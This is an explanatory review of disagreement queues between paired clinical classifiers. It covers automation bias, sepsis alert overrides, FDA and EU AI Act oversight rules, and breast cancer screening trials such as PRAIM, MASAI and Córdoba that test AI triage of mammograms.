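Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the clearest measurement of this bias. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

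*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a smaller effect in radiology residents judging simulated breast cases. The residents chose the right management 84.0% of the time with a correct AI estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. Those early in their training accounted for most of the drop. The difference between the two figures includes the benefit of correct estimates as well as the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm alone.

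Training also seemed to matter in the abstention experiment. Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy from 72% without AI to 51% among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and from 65% to 59% among physicians. The study was too small to test whether the drop really differed between the groups. Since the first group did slightly better than the physicians without AI, a less senior reviewer may be a good choice if the screen does not suggest an answer.

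Showing reviewers only one classifier's output is the worst option. In the nested queue, the high-recall classifier's positive result is wrong for 1,805 of 1,980 patients, so reviewers who saw it alone would either overdiagnose or learn to ignore it. The high-precision classifier's negative result is wrong for the other 175, who are the sick patients the review is meant to find.

Showing the reviewer both classifiers' outputs gives a full picture and reveals the rare case that only the high-precision classifier flags, which often points to faulty data. Hiding the outputs protects the reviewer's independence. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, favour this for second opinions on chest X-rays. They would ask the second reader whether the patient has a particular condition, without revealing the AI's output or the first radiologist's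 opinion.

A hospital can also combine the two by asking for the reviewer's judgement first and showing the outputs afterwards. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of human judgement and software output as a basic design choice, and mentions an existing classification into human-first and AI-first protocols. Human-first review takes longer because some reviewers will look at the case twice. It also records the reviewer's unaided opinion, which the hospital could later use to measure reviewers' skill or to fit a system such as CoDoC.

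Hiding the classifiers' outputs from clinicians achieves little if the queue contains only disagreements. In nearly all disagreements, the high-recall classifier flagged the patient and the high-precision one did not, so a clinician who knows why a patient is in the queue can guess both outputs. An independent review requires mixing in other patients, such as some that both classifiers marked positive.

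### Alerts that clinicians already override

Reviewers will come to the queue after years of poor alerts, particularly for sepsis. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) often cited sepsis alerts as an example of unhelpful ones and rarely found them accurate or informative. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that many doctors in training also find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

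The large number of false alerts, described earlier for the Epic model, helps explain why. Many alerts also repeat earlier ones. In the children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, repeats made up 54% of sepsis alerts in one winter and 51% in the next.

Actual override rates are easier to find for other kinds of alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. For warnings about drug interactions, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites an earlier study in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. The same review describes a medical centre whose alert system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically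 insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, and a more selective version produced 75% fewer alerts.

An override does not prove that the clinician ignored the problem. In 650 of the 742 overrides in the kidney study, the clinician's stated reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement, check the record or talk to the patient. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) argues that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. It recommends that managers also track response times, reasons for overrides and patient outcomes. For a disagreement queue, the most useful measures would be how many tasks reviewers opened in time and how many of the sick patients they recognised.

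### When the queue reduces alerts and when it adds to them

Whether the agreement rule saves work depends on what clinicians were doing before. The table uses the nested example with 5% prevalence.

| Previous practice and use of the rule | Work before, per 10,000 patients | Work with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians answered an alert for every positive from the high-recall classifier | 2,375 alerts | 395 alerts, 1,980 reviews |
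| Clinicians answered an alert for every positive from the high-precision classifier | 395 alerts | 395 alerts, 1,980 reviews |
| Clinicians read every scan, and the rule replaces their reading of agreed cases | 10,000 readings | 1,980 readings |
| Clinicians read every scan, and the rule adds a second reading of disagreements | 10,000 readings | 11,980 readings |

In the first row, interruptions fall by 83%, but only if the disagreements go on a list without alerting anyone. If each one triggers a pop-up, clinicians get as many alerts as before. In the second row, the rule adds 1,980 reviews and saves no time elsewhere. A hospital might still want it, because those reviews could find up to 175 more sick patients, but should not expect it to reduce alert fatigue.

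Counting only alerts can also understate the work involved. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) introduced COMPOSER, the sepsis model that Shashikumar and colleagues later combined with a language model. At an outside hospital, COMPOSER produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a standard neural network, depending on the department. But a patient for whom the answer is "I don't know" still needs someone's judgement, and the false-alarm count doesn't include that work.

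### Workload figures from chest and bone imaging

Sanchez and colleagues studied disagreement between a radiologist and an AI tool already in use at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam. Their data covered 9,775 patients, and the tool looked for about 20 kinds of finding on each chest X-ray. They report an average disagreement rate of 6.5% per finding, although the rates they list for individual findings average 5.3%.

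The share of patients with a disagreement is much higher than either figure, because each patient had many findings to disagree about. For 26.6% of patients, the radiologist and the AI disagreed about whether the film was normal. A hospital planning a queue should use the rate per patient.

The researchers then simulated a system in which another model predicts when the radiologist will disagree with the AI. If it predicts disagreement on an urgent finding, the radiologist must answer yes or no to that finding. If it predicts agreement, the system automatically includes the finding in the report or leaves it out, and the radiologist can change this. The system can also request a second opinion when the radiologist and the AI disagree on an urgent finding. The table compares the radiologists' work under this system with their work under a simpler one that lists everything the AI found.

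| Assumption | Change in work |
|---|---|
| Standard case: 3% false disagreement flags, 5% of urgent disagreements get a second reading | −4.8% |
| False flags fall to 1% | −9.6% |
| False flags rise to 10% | +12.0% |
| Every urgent disagreement gets a second reading | +6.7% |

A false flag is a predicted disagreement where the radiologist in fact agreed. By interpolation, the saving disappears when about 5% of agreements are falsely flagged. The limit is so low because real disagreements are rare. With a false-flag rate of 10%, about two thirds of all flags would be false, even if the model caught 80% of the real disagreements.

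These are estimates of effort, because the researchers guessed how long each action takes and used random draws in place of a real disagreement model. One radiologist had also labelled more than 99% of the images while able to see the AI's findings, which may have made disagreement look rarer than it would be between independent readers.

The definition of disagreement can make a review queue unmanageable. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared an AI tool with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and counted any difference in the presence, number, size or location of nodules. The two differed on 546 scans (84%). An expert reviewed these and agreed with the original report on all but two, an average of one correction per 273 reviews. Counting only discrepancies involving nodules that needed action would have reduced the queue to 340 scans, still more than half of the total.

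Radiologists also did well in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones. When most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. In both studies, however, one side of the disagreement was a human expert. When two classifiers disagree, nobody has judged the case yet, so each review is more likely to change the result.

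### A queue of hard patients or healthy ones

The abstention experiment also shows that clinicians tend to make more errors on the cases that the AI usually gets wrong. Without AI, they correctly judged 80% of the conditions that it usually got right, but only 66% of those it usually got wrong. Among conditions that were present, they missed 27% in the first group and 39% in the second.

If reviewers of the nested queue did only as well as clinicians did on the harder group, they would find about 107 of the queue's 175 sick patients. The system would then find 407 of the 500 sick patients overall, compared with 440 if reviewers caught 80% of those in the queue. Reviewers would also wrongly call 27% of the healthy patients in the queue positive, or about 490 people. Respiratory failure is a different problem from sepsis, so these figures are only a reason not to plan the review around clinicians'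 average accuracy.

When almost everyone in a queue is healthy, as in the nested queue at 1% prevalence, reviewers may start to dismiss patients by habit. Ancker and colleagues, cited in the 2025 review of shared decision support, found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number of alerts per patient rose.

Adding the agreed positives to the queue without labelling them would help with this. At 5% prevalence, it would add 395 reviews and raise the share of sick patients in the queue from 9% to 20%. Clinicians could also catch the 95 shared false alarms, though they might wrongly dismiss some of the 300 sick patients among the agreed positives. For sepsis, treatment of these patients should not wait for the review.

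Reviewers who struggle because the patients are borderline need more time, new tests or a senior colleague. If they struggle because nearly everyone in the queue is well, the hospital should raise the high-recall classifier's threshold or shorten the queue in some other way, provided the extra missed cases stay within its error limit.

### When the queue overflows

The thresholds should keep the average queue within the reviewers' capacity, as calculated earlier, but some shifts will still exceed it. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a proposal for monitoring intensive care patients, recommends that developers and clinicians agree an alert budget before anyone trains the model. Its example is a 20-bed unit where software scores each patient six times a day. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day. If they will accept only two, the alert rate has to fall to 1.7%.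 A similar budget for disagreements would set an agreed limit on the queue.

When there are more disagreements than clinicians can review, the most dangerous response is to let unreviewed tasks expire. This amounts to accepting the high-precision classifier's negative result, and no one would know which sick patients it had missed. Accepting the high-recall classifier's positive result instead would be safer for sick patients but could overload the department with unnecessary treatment when it is already busy.

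Reviewers can use limited time better by starting with the patients who have the highest scores. Patients with lower scores need a maximum waiting time, or reviewers may never get to them. When that time runs out, a named senior doctor should decide whether to call in another reviewer, postpone other work or return the patient to ordinary care with a note in the record. The software should not make that choice, because it has no information about how busy the department is or which other patients need attention.

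### US guidance on decision support

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's non-binding interpretation of which software for health professionals the law exempts from regulation as a medical device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version of 29 January 2026, which replaced one issued on 6 January.

Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must use the kind of medical information that clinicians normally discuss, and it must support their judgement without replacing it. It must also let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

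According to the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version discussed time-critical use under the third condition. The law firm says moving this to the fourth leaves the FDA's overall approach unchanged, and that the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

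A pair of sepsis classifiers would almost certainly count as a medical device, even if clinicians reviewed every patient. The guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. The 2024 classifiers would also fail the first condition, because their input comes from an ECG.

Agreed cases that no clinician reviews cannot meet the fourth condition. Leaving them unreviewed can still be legal, but the manufacturer cannot use the exemption and has to satisfy the FDA's rules for devices, with evidence for the way hospitals will use the product. A pair of classifiers would have the best chance of an exemption if it were for a non-urgent condition, used ordinary records, and had a clinician see every patient and the reasons behind each result.

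For meeting the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that software show which data it used and flag missing or unexpected values. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm. Reviewers facing two conflicting results need this information even when the software cannot qualify.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and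 authority.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg, lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards and support are ready.

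An earlier date could apply to some pairs. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and a pair that orders the worklist in an emergency department might be one of these. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for separately listed high-risk uses.

Article 14 requires a person to check every result only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the software works. Accepting cases on which the classifiers agree without review could therefore be lawful if trained staff audit a random sample, watch for changes in performance and can reverse results or switch the system off.

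A hospital that accepted cases both classifiers labelled negative, without auditing any of them, would find it much harder to defend its oversight as effective. Its staff could override a wrong result in theory, but they would have no way to find out which results were wrong. The arrangement would be even harder to defend for conditions where a missed case does more harm, such as sepsis, which can kill within hours if untreated.

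## Evidence from breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening provides the largest tests of software that decides the clear cases and leaves the doubtful ones to clinicians. Screening programmes X-ray hundreds of thousands of healthy women, and a biopsy confirms each cancer. In many countries two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), so researchers can compare the software with their readings.

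Researchers call this use of software decision referral. Its basic form uses one model with two cut-offs, rather than two models. Scans below the low cut-off count as confidently normal, those above the high cut-off as confidently suspicious, and radiologists judge the rest. Studies of this design provide evidence on where to set the cut-offs, how reviewers respond, and what happens to people whose scans no clinician checks. They cannot show whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes.

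In breast cancer screening, "recall" means calling a woman back for more tests, so studies use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers found.

### Double reading, the human version

In the German programme, two radiologists read each scan independently. If both consider it normal, the woman gets the all-clear. If either finds it suspicious, the two readers and a head radiologist discuss it at a consensus conference and decide whether to call her back. Some other programmes ask another radiologist to arbitrate. Unlike the agreement rule, the German system also sends scans to the conference when both readers find them suspicious.

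*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for 201,079 women whose radiologists worked without AI support. The two readers sent 21,996 scans (10.9%) to a conference and settled the rest by agreement. The conferences called back 7,727 women, of whom 1,202 had cancer, or about one cancer for every 18 scans discussed.

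Reviewing the disagreements between two radiologists finds many cancers. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that 23% of the cancers found by screening in Norway were flagged by only one of the two radiologists.

Human readers also share errors. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening found only about 70% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Many of the rest were probably interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening. Some, but not all, interval cancers are visible on the earlier scan. Norwegian radiologists who re-examined old scans judged that the original readers had missed 20% to 30% of the cancers in their review.

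### A simulation with two cut-offs

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated decision referral on stored scans. They collected 1,193,197 scans from eight German sites and tested on two sets totalling about 104,500 scans, 4,463 of them showing cancer. They chose the cut-offs on separate scans. The table gives results for the 82,851 test scans from two sites that supplied no training data.

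| Who decides | Scans correctly settled as normal by AI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone, one cut-off | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Both, cut-offs at 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Both, cut-offs at 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Both, cut-offs at 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

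The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures. In the fourth row it improved both because it decided only the scans on which it was most accurate. The other combinations show that a low cut-off that catches 99% of cancers leaves far more scans for radiologists than one that catches 95%.

However, Leibig and colleagues compared decision referral with one radiologist, whereas the German programme uses two. They included only cancers that double reading had found, leaving out interval cancers, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The other radiologist had already found every cancer that the AI added. The simulation therefore could not show that decision referral finds more cancers than existing practice.

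It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI, including the wrong ones. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the software, funded the study and took part in collecting and analysing the data.

### PRAIM, a test in routine screening

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara funded this study too, and helped design, interpret and write it.

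The PRAIM software used two models, which Vara tuned separately: one for high sensitivity, to pick out normal scans, and one for high specificity, to pick out suspicious ones. PRAIM is therefore closer than the 2022 simulation to combining a high-recall classifier with a high-precision one. But both models came from the same company and analyzed the same images, so they probably shared many errors.

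The software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and 1.5% as suspicious, and made no prediction for the remaining 42% or so. Radiologists still read every scan. When the software had tagged a scan as suspicious, the radiologist first judged it without help and saw a warning only after judging it normal. The radiologist could then accept or reject the warning. PRAIM therefore tested the software as an aid to radiologists, and no woman received a result from the software alone.

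#### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the viewing software with AI. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the others, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. This put more healthy women in the AI group.

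Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They adjusted the results for the radiologists who had read each scan and for whether the AI had tagged it normal. The table's rates of women called back without cancer are calculated from the published figures.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group, raw | No AI, raw | AI group, adjusted | No AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
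| Women called back | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Women called back without cancer | 38.1 | 32.4 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group in both the raw and adjusted figures. The adjusted increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The result for false callbacks is less certain because they were less frequent without AI in the raw figures but less frequent with AI after adjustment. Several checks support the adjustment. For example, when the researchers tested a placebo in place of the AI, the method found a difference of only 0.8%. However, radiologists may still have chosen the AI for reasons the adjustment missed, and only a randomised trial could rule this out.

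More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Its rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some of these early cancers would never have caused harm, so finding them may lead to unnecessary treatment.

#### How radiologists answered the warnings

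In the AI group, the software classified 3,959 scans as suspicious. Radiologists had already judged many of them suspicious, so the software showed a warning for only 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings and rejected the other 1,156 (52%). The accepted warnings led to 541 callbacks and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 warnings shown.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may overstate the benefit, because a warning appeared when one reader called the scan normal, and the other reader might have sent some of those scans to the conference anyway. The value of the rejected warnings is unknown, because some women whose scans triggered them may have had cancers that surfaced later. The researchers planned to examine this after two to three years.

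#### Scans tagged as normal

Radiologists in the AI group called back 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 95 callbacks per cancer, compared with six for the group's other callbacks. Accepting the normal tags without review would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm but missed the 20 cancers. According to *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, false alarms can cause anxiety about breast cancer for up to three years and make women less likely to return for screening.

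Radiologists may also have read tagged scans less carefully. They found 13 cancers per 100,000 tagged scans in the AI group, compared with 23 per 100,000 in the group without AI (25 cancers in 107,164 scans). Automation bias could explain this difference, but so could chance, because the numbers are small. Radiologists may also have moved the odd-looking scans to their usual software.

The study's best-known workload figure, a cut of 56.7%, comes from a later calculation in which no radiologist read the tagged scans. In that scenario, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and callbacks were 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans exactly as they did in the study. Reading time would fall by only about 43%, because tagged scans were quicker to read (39 seconds on average, compared with 67 for the others).

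### Scans that no radiologist reads

Verboom and colleagues simulated a system in which AI could clear women or call them back. The study, described in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), used 41,469 scans from Utrecht, half to set the thresholds and half to test them. For each scan, the AI estimated the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. Two radiologists would read a scan only when the AI was uncertain.

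The AI made high-confidence predictions for 38% of scans. The simulated system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans and called back 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading. It missed one cancer that screening had found, a carcinoma in situ in a 52-year-old woman. Her two radiologists had disagreed, and arbitration had led to the diagnosis.

The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious area of the scan. For a yes-or-no question, entropy depends only on the probability and is highest at 50%. The method is therefore much like setting two cut-offs on one score, even though the software outputs uncertainty separately.

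The AI was much better at separating cancers from healthy scans when it was certain (an area under the curve of 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). But Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the scans the AI left to them. Clinicians in the abstention experiment showed the same pattern.

Under this system, the AI alone would make 19% of the decisions to call a woman back. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their scan, and suggested that radiologists could check the AI's callbacks as well as the uncertain cases. Dutch public bodies and the Dutch Cancer Society funded the work. The team next plans to study 84,000 women (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

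#### The Córdoba trial

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested automatic clearance on new patients in Córdoba, Spain, and published the results in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial applied two strategies to the scans of the same 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the AI strategy, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and automatically labelled scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the other scans with the AI's help.

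The AI labelled 19,917 scans as normal, cutting the number of readings by 63.6%. Radiologists also read these scans under the standard strategy, so researchers could count the cancers among them without leaving the women undiagnosed.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | 5.5% |
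| False positives | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, but it also missed 24 that standard reading detected, for a net gain of 30. Of those 24, 11 were in scans that were automatically labelled normal and that no radiologist read, and radiologists using AI missed the other 13. Radiologists using AI found all 54 additional cancers. If they had also read the scans labelled normal, they might have found up to 11 more.

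The trial's limit for callbacks was a relative increase of 5%, but the AI strategy increased them by 14.8%. OncoDaily correctly reports that the strategy exceeded the limit, while Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it met it. Local rules may have contributed to the increase. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, explains that Córdoba has no arbitration and calls a woman back if either reader wants to. In Germany, a consensus conference can overrule a reader whom the AI has made too suspicious. Neither OncoDaily nor Allegretto names the trial's funder.

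Nine of the 11 cancers in the cleared scans were in women who had tomosynthesis, a newer technique that builds a layered image from several X-rays. The table shows how many scans of each type the AI cleared, estimated from the published workload figures.

| Scans the software labelled normal | Number | Cancers radiologists found among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, both groups | 262,055 | 45 | 1 in 5,800 |
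| Córdoba, ordinary mammograms | about 10,760 | 2 | 1 in 5,400 |
| Córdoba, tomosynthesis | about 9,150 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

The overall rate in Córdoba was 1 in 1,800, but the rate for one technique was about five times that for the other. The counts are small, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. A programme that uses both techniques should test the low cut-off separately for each.

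All these rates are also too low, because they count only cancers that radiologists found. A cancer that the AI and the radiologists both missed looks like a correct negative until the woman develops symptoms.

### Interval cancers and the MASAI trial

Software and radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports results from Norway for the AI version used in Córdoba. That version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version scored 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers this high, but the share of interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%, so the update did not help with the cancers that radiologists miss. Many interval cancers may not be visible on the scan, which would limit any software that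 reads only the image.

The strongest evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its final results. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The trial therefore tested dropping the second reader for scores of 1 to 9, not clearing scans without a radiologist. Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial.

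| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading does not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the observed 12% fall could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports similar false-positive rates, 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

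The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Screening may have caught them one round early, which could help the women, or some may never have caused harm. Sensitivity rises in either case because the extra cancers count as successes. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

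Gommers said that the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals, since at least one radiologist has to read each scan. MASAI is good evidence that a programme can safely reserve its second reader for high-risk scans. It does not show whether a programme can safely leave low-risk scans unread. Testing this would require a randomised trial of automatic clearance with at least two years of follow-up.

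### Pairing a radiologist with the software

Other studies have replaced one of the two human readers with AI. In the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, described in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, researchers compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists for 55,581 women. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, and scans that scored above the AI's cut-off went to a consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged them. According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary of the results, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers and called back 4% fewer women than two radiologists did.

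Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, kept both radiologists and added the AI as an extra reader that could send scans for arbitration after double reading. This process found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. It can catch errors that both radiologists make, but it requires more arbitration.

A disagreement can also lead to a different test. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in women with negative mammograms whose AI risk scores were high. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Rereading the same mammograms might have helped much less, because an MRI can show tumours that a mammogram does not.

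The United Kingdom is preparing a much larger trial, called EDITH. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, it will include 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether software can replace the second reader. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

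### What applies to sepsis and ward alerts

The very low error rates among cleared mammograms depend on how rare cancer is, so they do not carry over to sepsis. In PRAIM, screening found cancer in only 0.6% of women. The software tagged as normal 1.6% of the scans with a known cancer and 57% of the others. If a model did equally well in a group where 12.5% of patients had the disease, as in the sepsis study by Balaji and colleagues, about 1 in 260 patients tagged normal would be ill, instead of 1 in 5,800. The reconstructed sepsis results were even worse, with sepsis in about 1 in 59 agreed negatives. This comparison makes PRAIM look better than it should, because its count leaves out interval cancers.

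Low prevalence also lowers the precision of positive results in screening. PRAIM's software classified 7,099 scans as confidently suspicious, but radiologists found only 2,881 cancers in the whole study, so at most 41% of those scans could have shown a known cancer. That was acceptable because the only immediate consequence was a second look by a radiologist. A positive that both classifiers agree on needs much higher precision if it leads straight to antibiotics.

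Screening also allows more time, since a conference can wait until the next day. Radiologists read mammograms as their main work and have everything they need on the screen. Reading times and workload savings from screening are therefore poor guides to staffing a sepsis queue, where reviews are urgent and may require a bedside examination.

Missed cases are harder to count in a hospital ward than in breast cancer screening. An untreated breast cancer usually grows until someone finds it, and Gommers and colleagues could look for it over two years, but a missed case of sepsis may never appear in the records.

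The findings about staff behaviour are more likely to apply. PRAIM's warnings appeared for fewer than 1% of scans, only after the radiologist had given an opinion, and radiologists accepted nearly half of them. A hospital could copy this for agreed positives by interrupting a clinician only if they had already assessed the patient and ruled out sepsis. Staff are also likely to use new software mainly where it is convenient, as the German radiologists did, which would make a simple comparison of patients assessed with and without it misleading.

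Thresholds need local checks in any setting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored British scans, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. Vital signs and blood tests probably vary between hospitals at least as much as X-ray images do, so a hospital should run a pair of sepsis classifiers in the background before using their results.

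The Córdoba trial is a good model for that trial period. Clinicians would assess every patient as usual, without seeing the classifiers' results, and the hospital would count how many patients labelled negative by both classifiers turned out to have sepsis. The Córdoba trial needed 31,301 women to find 11 cancers among the cleared scans. In the nested example with 5% prevalence, about 4,400 emergency patients would be enough to find 11 missed cases, provided usual care was thorough enough to detect them.
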